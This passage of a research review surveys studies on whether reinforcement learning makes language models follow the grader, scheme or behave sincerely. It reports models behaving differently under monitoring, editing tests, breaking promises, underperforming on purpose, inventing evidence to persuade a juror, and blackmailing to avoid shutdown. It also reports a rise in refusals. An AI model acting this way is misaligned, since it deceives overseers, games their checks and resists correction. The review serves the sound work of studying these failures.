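The scores would look the same whichever motive had started ahead. Chance can also affect which motive ends up ahead. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two equally common motives often ended with one far more common than the other, depending on which the model happened to sample early on. Smaller batches and larger steps made the outcome more variable.

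Mitrani Hadida and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model, the one that follows company rules under monitoring so that it can stay in service and help more people. They trained it only on monitored tasks, so its unmonitored behavior didn't affect the reward. The gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 10 percentage points to 95 in a sales task, from 1 to 61 in a programming task, and from 18 to 43 in a task about withholding answers.

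The model's earlier traits seem to account for most of this. A control model without them went through the same reinforcement learning and showed no such gap in two of the three tasks. It showed some gap in the third, but apparently because it was following the policy rather than reasoning about oversight. But the control had received much less preparatory training of any kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traits.

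The researchers had also worded the requests to bring out as much of this reasoning as possible before reinforcement learning began. That training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had started to shrink by the end. They reproduced the result fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in the Nemotron models they tried. The result shows that a head start can grow even when the reward doesn't favor it. If the model had started out mostly following rules for their own sake, the same process might have entrenched that instead.

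### How a flawed reward breaks the tie

Sincere systems score as well as reward-seekers, schemers and suitable patchworks only if the grader makes no errors that the others can exploit. If the grader does make such errors, strong enough selection removes sincere systems along with incompetent ones.

Geodesic gives an example in which honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. Suppose a model starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 90% failures, so the average score is 0.082. The formula gives honest work a push of 0.09 × 0.718, or about 0.065, and cheating a push of 0.01 × 0.918, or about 0.009. At first, then, training strengthens honest work about seven times as much as cheating.

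Later, the model works honestly in 99% of its attempts and cheats in 1%. The average score is now 0.802, so honest work scores slightly below average and training begins to weaken it. Cheating scores well above average and becomes more common. In the idealized version of this setup, enough training always ends in cheating. A developer who stopped early would have a mostly honest system and no sign that further training would lead it to cheat.

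This example supports the claim that harder selection can remove sincere systems, but the cheating that replaces honest work may be habit rather than mimicry. The example also depends on the model trying to cheat, which is one reason for developers to care what a model is like before reinforcement learning.

### When varied tasks favor thinking about reward

Training on many kinds of task might favor mimicry over habits, because asking "what will the grader reward?" could help on almost any task, while a habit such as special-casing a test helps only on tasks that have tests.

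The essay *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use task-specific skills. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with use, and both rates can eventually reach the same maximum. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it has the higher success rate.

On a single task, reward-seeking prevails over task-specific skill if it starts out more successful and the skill is slow to catch up. It can also prevail from an equal start if it improves much faster. If the skill catches up early, reward-seeking loses its advantage before it has spread.

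When a model trains on many tasks, practice on one carries over to others. In the simplest case, where all tasks are alike, adding tasks has the same effect as making both reward-seeking and the ordinary skills quicker to learn on a single task. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as the ordinary skills, it takes over once the number of tasks exceeds a critical value, even if it was very rare at first.

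That critical number rises as the starting probability falls, and each tenfold drop in the probability multiplies it by roughly the same factor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reward-seeking needs 10 tasks to take over from a starting probability of 1 in 100, and 50 tasks from 1 in 1,000. It would then need about 250 tasks from 1 in 10,000. Simulations in which the tasks differed from each other showed a similar pattern.

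The argument here depends heavily on the assumed advantage of reward-seeking. Knowing what the grader wants doesn't help a model that can't write the program, and one reader of the essay suggests that reward-seeking might merely depend on ordinary skill. In that case, it would be easier to develop the skill alone. Another reader points out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of a sincere wish to do what the user asked. If the grader is accurate, it's unclear why a model would do better by thinking about the grader than about the user.

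The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve attempts that involve reasoning about reward. It proposes experiments on small models to measure the quantities involved. Until someone runs them, the toy model is more a reason to look for an effect of variety than evidence that there is one.

### Counting the possible schemers

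The prior probability of each equally fit motive might also depend on how many goals are compatible with it. In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, a sincere system has to want gold coins, but a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wanted them over the long term and expected good scores to help. On a strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than sincere systems.

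Carlsmith doesn't put most weight on this version, because training could favor one class of motive even if another class is larger. Similarly, a city might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may well go to a Mexican one if he prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless there is a reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this argument isn't especially principled.

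Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned addition from 992 problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. By this reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, but it generalized to them.

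Other researchers deliberately produced image classifiers that scored nearly perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training doesn't produce these bad networks, even though they were often close to the good ones it does produce.

A count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds a biological example. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse, perhaps hardly any would give it legs, but evolution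 produces legs all the time.

These objections defeat the strict argument. They weaken the hazy one less, because training could favor networks that generalize without favoring sincere ones. A network that can do only the sums it has seen has failed to learn addition, but a schemer has learned its tasks and pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

Belrose and Pope offer reasons to think training disfavors schemers in particular. Scheming seems to require long chains of reasoning, which they expect to be hard for networks that work like collections of shallower networks. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues.

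Models that write out their reasoning before they act can get around the first obstacle. As for the second, the model that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained learned to change its behavior according to a small file that indicated whether anyone was monitoring it. Both points weaken the case that networks can't easily become schemers, though neither shows that schemers are likely.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a goal beyond its patterns of behavior. If a frog snaps at both flies and small black dots, there may be no fact about which it is after. This is a good reason not to picture a goal as a separate part that training could swap for another. But a sincere system and a mimic still differ in how they behave when the evaluator isn't looking or rewards the wrong thing.

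### What scheming costs

Advocates of the counting argument sometimes add that training favors simplicity and that schemers can have simpler goals, since there are so many to choose from. Carlsmith compares this advantage with the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that scheming requires. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of the parameters. A schemer could save at most that much by not needing one of these concepts. In his earlier example, deciding to play along used a thousandth of the model's computation. Parameters and computation aren't strictly comparable, but the disadvantage looks larger to him.

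The schemer's disadvantage also grows with what it tries to do. If it waits for an opportunity, it has to tell real ones from traps, which Carlsmith compares to deciding when it is safe to steal in a police state where the authorities constantly stage fake opportunities. Quietly sabotaging its developers' work would put it at a greater disadvantage, since it would also have to cover its tracks and often depart from the behavior that scores best.

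With an accurate grader, training could favor sincere systems even if pretending lowers a schemer's score only slightly. Geodesic notes that a schemer sometimes defects, so scheming explains rewarded actions slightly less well than sincere motives do, and training might gradually shift weight toward sincere motives even if they started out much rarer. That shift could be too slow to matter in a training run of ordinary length. A flawed grader may also give the schemer more points than it loses by pretending.

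Selection on behavior may not be the main influence on a system's eventual motives. One of the behavioral selection model's authors later acknowledged that the model leaves out the effects of reflection, which might turn out to be the dominant cause of those motives. A system that thinks about its own aims could revise them in ways that no grader rewarded. Systems with lasting memories that talk to each other might also spread motives among themselves after release, much as people acquire many of theirs from their culture.

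## Whether more reinforcement learning makes models follow the grader

Toy models of training suggest ways reward-seeking could grow, but only measurements can establish whether it does. The most direct measurements come from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. As described earlier, they train two copies of a model on invented documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader and another party want, then compare how the copies behave.

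### How the researchers change a model's beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. When the researchers tried it, one model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Seeking reward can therefore make a model look loyal to users. Training on documents instead makes the preference background knowledge, much as a student might know that an examiner dislikes long answers.

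For each party and each preference, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and company style guides. The documents describe what the party prefers but never show an AI acting on it, because a model might imitate the example. The parties are the grader, the people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. European Union law is a control, because the researchers expected it to matter little to a model writing code. Most of the preferences concern points of Python style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.

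Earlier, the gap between the two copies was a difference in percentage points. For most of their comparisons, the researchers use log-odds instead:

gap = logit R(grader for, other party against) − logit R(grader against, other party for)

Here R is how often the model's code has the feature, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 59%, because the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by only 1.4. We need such a scale because a model that already uses double quotes 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, however closely it follows the grader.

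### Testing the method on models with known targets

To test whether their method would point to the grader for every model, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. One was trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The researchers then checked whether the method could identify the right party for each version.

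It identified the right party on all four sets of coding tasks for the versions that served the grader and the leadership. For example, the version that served the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader and the users disagreed about how to build a list in Python.

The user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader over the users on three of the four sets. The researchers blame this version's training rather than the method. It had learned its role less thoroughly than the other two versions, but it had still moved towards the users compared with the original gpt-oss-120b, which already favored the grader. If they are right, the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for determining whom a single model serves. The argument about optimization pressure relies on the comparison.

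Another weakness of the test is that the researchers gave each version its target by training it on a fairly small number of examples, which may have taught it superficial patterns. A method that detects such patterns won't necessarily detect a preference that formed over a long run of reinforcement learning.

### The o3 training run

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from the reinforcement learning that developed its capabilities, before OpenAI gave it any safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of parties, style features and directions, then ran each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

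On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the gap between grader and users had grown. They don't know why. These tasks may prompt less reward-seeking, or the model may be less likely to recall the documents while working on them.

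In a test of honesty, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. At the early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later.

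The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little, perhaps because the model already assumed this. Other documents said that the grader rewarded honesty but OpenAI's leadership preferred finished work. After reading those, the model nearly always kept its promise, against the leadership's supposed wishes. A large gap therefore means that a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, not that the behavior is bad.

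The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. In a transcript the researchers selected from the first test, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran tests on the code and that an honest refusal would fail them. It made the promise, used the tool anyway, and described this in its reasoning as deception.

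These results address only one of the three meanings of "share", which is how much evaluator-directed reasoning influences a single model's behavior. They don't show how likely a training run is to produce a mimic, because the researchers followed only one run. They also don't show what fraction of released models are mimics, because o3 was trained further before its release.

### Other explanations for the growing gap

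The late checkpoint might follow the grader more because it is better at using what it has read. On ten of the 14 sets of tasks, among the answers with the longest reasoning, it mentioned a preference from the documents about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint.

To check whether this explains the result, Højmark and colleagues looked only at answers in which the model had correctly recalled some party's preference. The gap in the grader's favor still grew. But this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so the check relies on few cases. Restricting the answers this way may also remove part of what they were trying to measure, because a model more inclined to follow its grader will probably reason about the grader more often.

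The results gave less support to other explanations. The late checkpoint favored the grader more even among answers with equally long reasoning. All four checkpoints could accurately identify the grader's preferences when asked directly. The late checkpoint judged the documents slightly less realistic, but this was true for all four parties.

Chance variation between rounds of document training is also unlikely to explain the honesty result. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most six percentage points, far less than the late checkpoint's 78-point gap. However, the five repeats shared most of their documents, so fully independent repeats might have varied more.

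The cause of the growth in reward-seeking is a larger uncertainty. Between the early and late checkpoints, the model received more training, but it also became more capable and worked on more tasks. There was no second run with weaker pressure or a better grader for comparison. The result therefore shows that reward-seeking grew during this run, but not which part of the training was responsible.

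Most of the tasks were also short. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ from the long, complex work, such as automated AI research, where failures would matter most. Models seem to have more trouble recalling the documents in complex settings, so the method may not extend easily to that work. Future models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their reaction.

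### Models that learned to cheat

A second comparison involves models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues then changed the beliefs of these models and their original versions, using documents that didn't mention editing tests.

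| | Original model | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Each figure is the gap in the grader's favor, in percentage points, averaged over the three opposing parties. The figures cover one style choice on short Python problems, whether to build a list with a compact expression or a loop.

A habit of editing tests would not explain a change in how a model builds lists, so the wider gaps suggest that the two models had learned something more general about pleasing graders. This is better evidence about cause than the o3 results because each model can be compared with its original version.

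But the effect was four times as large in gpt-oss-120b as in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with the difference. The documents may also have affected Kimi K2.5 less because they described graders and leaders at OpenAI, which didn't make Kimi. Either way, we can't assume that the same amount of training on a flawed grader produces the same amount of reward-seeking in every model.

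### What the model wrote about oversight

Researchers can also look for the same trend by reading what a model writes while it reasons. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, did this for the same part of o3's training, so their findings complement the belief experiments but aren't a second, independent case. But they report that metagaming, meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, also increased in more recent training runs.

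On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of its training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, so the model wasn't calling everything an alignment test. Metagaming in general rose on both kinds of task. In a test where the model has to report measurements that exceed a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

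The model seems to have become more inclined to think about tests without becoming better at spotting them. According to OpenAI's version of the study, researchers showed the model transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use, and it didn't get significantly better at answering during this period. A mimic must be able to recognize evaluation and be inclined to act on it, and here mainly the inclination seems to have changed.

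This kind of reasoning isn't easy to count because the model's vocabulary changed during training. It increasingly referred to overseers and scores with words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading. The model also used "Redwood", the name of a research organization, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing.

More metagaming didn't consistently lead to worse conduct. There was no significant net change in misbehavior in the survey about power described earlier, but in many other tests misaligned actions became more common or stayed at a similar high rate. The researchers never saw the model take on a villainous character, as some models do after training on harmful examples, and they saw very little successful cheating in the training tasks during this period. Reasoning about graders can therefore increase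 even when there is little visible cheating for training to reward, perhaps because such reasoning helps on many tasks.

A model might also work out what the grader wants but still do what the user asked, or it might follow the grader's preference without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic of unwritten reasoning. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward, so the representation was helping the model score well.

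### After safety training

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model and found that the results differed greatly between tests.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting measurements that exceed a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
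| Answering questions when a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, which asks for a piece of software that can't be written, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The apparent success in the first row has two possible explanations. Safety training may have taught the model to report honestly for good reasons, or it may have taught the model what graders want in this kind of situation and to stop writing about graders. The researchers are still looking for a way to distinguish these explanations, and the belief experiments suggest one. If the released model would falsify the measurements after reading that graders reward it, its honesty would depend on the grader. If it stayed honest, the first explanation would be more likely.

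The second row fits less well with the idea that safety training removes the problem. Metagaming and deliberate underperformance both became more common, at least partly as a way to avoid the consequences of a high score. The underperformance persisted across many variations of the test. The late checkpoint came from only a portion of o3's capabilities training, so later training of other kinds may also have contributed.

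Visible metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding tool inside the company, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down. They come from different models, so they can't be compared with each other or with the test results.

### Training a model to persuade

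In all these experiments, the grader checks finished work, but a grader can also be a listener the model has to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Central Criminal Court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

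Both models became far more persuasive. Jurors who started out stubborn, at 10%, ended up at about 96% on average. The models also made more than four times as many fabricated claims, and with stubborn jurors the number rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one trial, over a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the model claimed without support from the evidence that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The models also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned tactics per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence and pressing the juror to change their mind.

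The models lied more when honest persuasion was harder. The smaller model used false information in 73% of trials after training with neutral jurors, who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials after training with stubborn ones. This resembles the cheating that Rogero found on harder programming tasks.

Across 8,800 attempts, after adjusting for differences between cases and prompts, the tactics most strongly associated with convincing a juror included false information and misrepresentation, but also logical argument and some other legitimate tactics. The reward didn't depend on whether a model lied, so training could strengthen whichever effective tactics the models found first.

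Not all the fabrications were lies, because the models had sometimes lost track of what was in evidence. Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked each checkpoint whether they were true. Later checkpoints were worse at spotting fabrications, even though fabrications from later in training were easier to spot. The models also did worse when asked mid-trial, as prosecutor, than when asked outside the trial.

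But confusion doesn't fully explain the misaligned tactics. When the researchers also trained the models to recognize fabrications, the models learned to do so almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. Some models received a list of forbidden tactics, repeated in their reasoning that these were forbidden, and used them anyway. Penalizing each misaligned tactic cut their number by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness then improved much less.

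Of the studies here, the persuasion study shows most clearly that pressure to satisfy a flawed evaluator can make behavior worse. It is weaker evidence about mimics, because nobody tested whether the models tracked what the juror believed. A model that had learned a general habit of inventing evidence would have earned the same reward. The models also fabricated more when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on, but either a habit or a strategy could explain that.

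### Reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward

An online dispute about the o3 studies also centers on the difference between habit and strategy. A critic who works with current models every day argues that reinforcement learning can produce both reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward. A model repeats a reflex whatever the evidence, whereas flexible pursuit of reward changes with the evidence, as when a model fails to get into a computer system one way and looks for another.

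A model's irritating habits of style are reflexes. A user may explain that a phrase annoys him, and the model may agree, explain well why it doesn't work on him, and then use it again. A model that was trying to please the user, or even to please a crude judge of whether the user was pleased, would have stopped.

The critic believes that nearly all the faults people see in everyday use are reflexes, and that models flexibly pursue reward mainly in settings that look as if they will be scored, such as an exam or a benchmark. Models that cheated heavily in METR's tests hardly ever cheat in the critic's own programming work. If they pursued reward everywhere, they would waste time searching for answer keys that don't exist, and few people would pay for them. The critic has also noticed that models shown a numerical score fixate on it and find useless ways to raise it. When they get the same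 criteria as a description of what the user wants, their work is much closer to what the user had in mind.

One of the researchers behind both o3 studies replied that other experienced users do see models cheat in ordinary programming, and that nobody claims they do it all the time. The researcher also cited the belief experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The critic had already accepted that this happens in some situations, so the remaining disagreement is about how common it is outside tests.

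The belief experiments are evidence of flexible pursuit, as the critic defines it, because a reflex to use double quotes wouldn't reverse when the model learned that graders prefer single ones. But the experiments used coding tasks, many of which look like graded work, so they can't show what the model would do in a casual conversation. It is also unclear whether the prospect of a score triggers the behavior, because test tasks also tend to be long and the model works on them without a person checking in. Researchers could test this by varying the score and the supervision separately.

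The critic also objects that the definition of metagaming depends on what the writer of a prompt had in mind. Under identical instructions, reasoning about how the work will be graded counts as metagaming if the writer didn't expect it, but not if the writer did. One published example comes from a test that asks the model whether a text is part of a process developers use to oversee the model, a question it can hardly answer without thinking about oversight.

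The researcher conceded that the concept is crude but maintained that it describes something real. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples, the model considers breaking an instruction not to use code and decides against it because someone might be monitoring, although the task hadn't mentioned a monitor. The objection makes the exact rates of metagaming hard to interpret, but it is weaker against the belief experiments, which measure what a model does and don't require anyone to decide which thoughts belong to the task.

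### Why this isn't yet evidence of hidden aims

A model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes is a mimic, but it may have no secret plan. The gap that Højmark and colleagues measure doesn't distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from schemers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise expect metagaming to be hard to classify as either. The late checkpoint's reasoning was so long and convoluted that they sometimes couldn't tell whether it identified its situation as training or a test.

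The late checkpoint was open about following the grader. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a note attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model wrote that it would ignore the user and satisfy the grader. This openness is only weak evidence against scheming. A schemer that feared discovery would have had reason to keep quiet, but this model had not yet had any safety training and may not have expected to be penalized for such statements.

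A schemer and a model that only wants approval should behave differently when convinced that nobody is grading them and nobody will. The schemer could then turn to its own goal. The model that wants approval would have nothing left to pursue, and Højmark and colleagues point out that its behavior would no longer be tied to what its developers intend. It might fall back on the habits it learned from ordinary text, which could be decent.

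## Whether training for good behavior carries over to new situations

Besides rewarding finished work, developers train models directly for good conduct, for example by giving high scores to honest answers. The results can help test the argument about mimics, because if selecting on behavior mainly produced mimics, good conduct should fail to carry over to situations unlike those in training.

Mimics and systems with narrow good habits fail in different situations. A system with a narrow good habit may lapse on an unfamiliar task even when someone is clearly grading it. A mimic can handle unfamiliar tasks if it can guess what the evaluator would like, but it should lapse once it believes nobody is evaluating it. Good behavior on a new kind of test is therefore evidence against a narrow habit, but only weak evidence against mimicry. Good behavior on an unfamiliar task that the model believes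 is ordinary use is evidence against both.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Researchers had already seen bad behavior spread well beyond the task a model was trained on. In 2025, Owain Evans and his co-authors trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then advised a bored user to try random expired medications and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure. Some people in AI safety found this hopeful, because a few examples of good behavior might spread just as widely.

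Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested that idea at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model then wrote conversations that called for one of these traits in one of twelve fields, such as medicine, law or engineering. A good answer might correct an unsupported medical claim or plan a staged rollout of a risky software update. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer, and reinforcement learning rewarded answers that met them.

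These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual mixture of tasks. The researchers trained a baseline model on the usual mixture alone, using the same amount of computation. They then compared the two models on 53 evaluations that were independent of the new conversations and covered topics including deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The model with the trait training did better on 44, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

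The researchers trained another model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations, then tested it outside health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. On programming tasks with no honest solution, it scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.14 for the baseline, a large improvement that still leaves a lot of cheating. Its gain of 3.7 points on a general measure of misalignment could have been due to chance. The effect also carried over in the other direction, as a model whose conversations left out health and science improved on the health evaluations.

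To test whether practice at difficult conversations alone could explain these gains, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. Both models had the same tasks in the same proportions, so the difference comes from what the grader rewarded.

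That comparison counts against the view that the amount of pressure determines the outcome, because the researchers changed only the content of the reward. It doesn't show what much more of the trait reward would do.

The trait training also didn't reduce any ability that the researchers measured. The model scored higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions (76% against 72%) and on realistic software tasks (31% against 23%), so any points it lost by behaving well were too few to show here.

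### Refusals, recognized tests and good guesses about graders

A model can do well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Some of the tests call for a refusal, but the increase in everyday conversations suggests the model also became more cautious in general.

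The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that neither model refused. This comparison may overstate the model's advantage, since it leaves out any questions that the model refused and would have answered badly. But refusals can't easily explain gains on so many evaluations.

It is harder to rule out that the model learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. This gap could arise because the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, or because the real-use evaluations left less room for improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues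 acknowledge that awareness of evaluation may have contributed to the results.

The model may also have become better at predicting graders. The training criteria describe what an honest and careful assistant would do, and most alignment tests reward much the same behavior. A mimic that learned what graders reward could use that knowledge on all of these tests, including those on subjects it never trained on.

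As a somewhat different check, the researchers began some conversations with a prompt that told the model to adopt a harmful character, and others with a prompt that encouraged careful medical advice. The table gives average scores on five health and mental health evaluations.

| | No added prompt | Harmful medical character | Character that gives disallowed mental health answers | Careful medical character |
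|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| With trait training | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The baseline model mostly followed the prompts. The trait-trained model resisted the harmful ones but responded to the helpful one about as much as the baseline did, so it was not simply doing what the prompt's writer wanted. It could still have been aiming for a high score from the developers' grader, which would have favored resistance.

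Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained the model to give bad medical advice, to see whether it would still behave well elsewhere. Its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, while the score of a comparison model that had received no reinforcement learning fell by 0.46. This difference is not strong evidence that the good conduct was deeply ingrained, because ordinary reinforcement learning might have made a model equally hard to change.

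### Training on the test and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to correct Anthropic's models' misbehavior in fictional dilemmas. The models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these dilemmas 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers that declined the unethical option. They then tried answers to the same kind of dilemma that also explained the ethical reasons for declining. Finally, they used conversations in which a person, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

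| Training data | Amount | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, bait declined | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, bait declined with reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about 1/28 of the data. It also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because developers lose a way to detect the problem while most of it remains.

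Anthropic has seen this in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like these, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader safety training. The blackmail test alone would have given an evaluator little reason to prefer either model. The audits can't establish whether Sonnet 4.5 was a mimic that recognized the test or had learned a narrow habit of behaving well in that kind of dilemma.

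The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of 1%. They also tried choosing training examples by their scores from the grader Anthropic used for reinforcement learning at the time. This worked even less well than choosing examples in which the model had merely declined the bait, apparently because the grader judged such situations poorly.

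### Why reasons might carry over

Examples of good behavior are compatible with many different aims, but an explanation of the behavior can favor one aim over another. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in which two identical models read different documents and then learned the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. One model's documents explained these preferences by pro-American values, and the other's explained them by affordability. The first model then favored pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. Both had the same behavioral training, so the difference must have come from the explanations.

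The same method reduced blackmail and similar misconduct from 54% to 7% in one openly available model and from 68% to 5% in another. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers, reduced the rates only to 14% and 48%. Li's team didn't test whether either model would keep its values under reinforcement learning.

In the behavioral selection model, learning the reasons for good conduct would change the starting odds, which decide between motives that score equally well. But a consistent flaw in the grader can eventually outweigh favorable starting odds. Suppose learning the reasons makes a sincere motive nine times as likely as a mimic's, and the grader's errors then multiply the odds in the mimic's favor by 1.001 at each update. After 10,000 updates, the mimic's motive is about 2,400 times as likely as the sincere one.

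Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of teaching the constitution with documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Capabilities training, during which o3 came to follow its grader more closely, would be a harder test. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Most of their experiments also trained the model to imitate written examples instead of scoring the model's own attempts, though they report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

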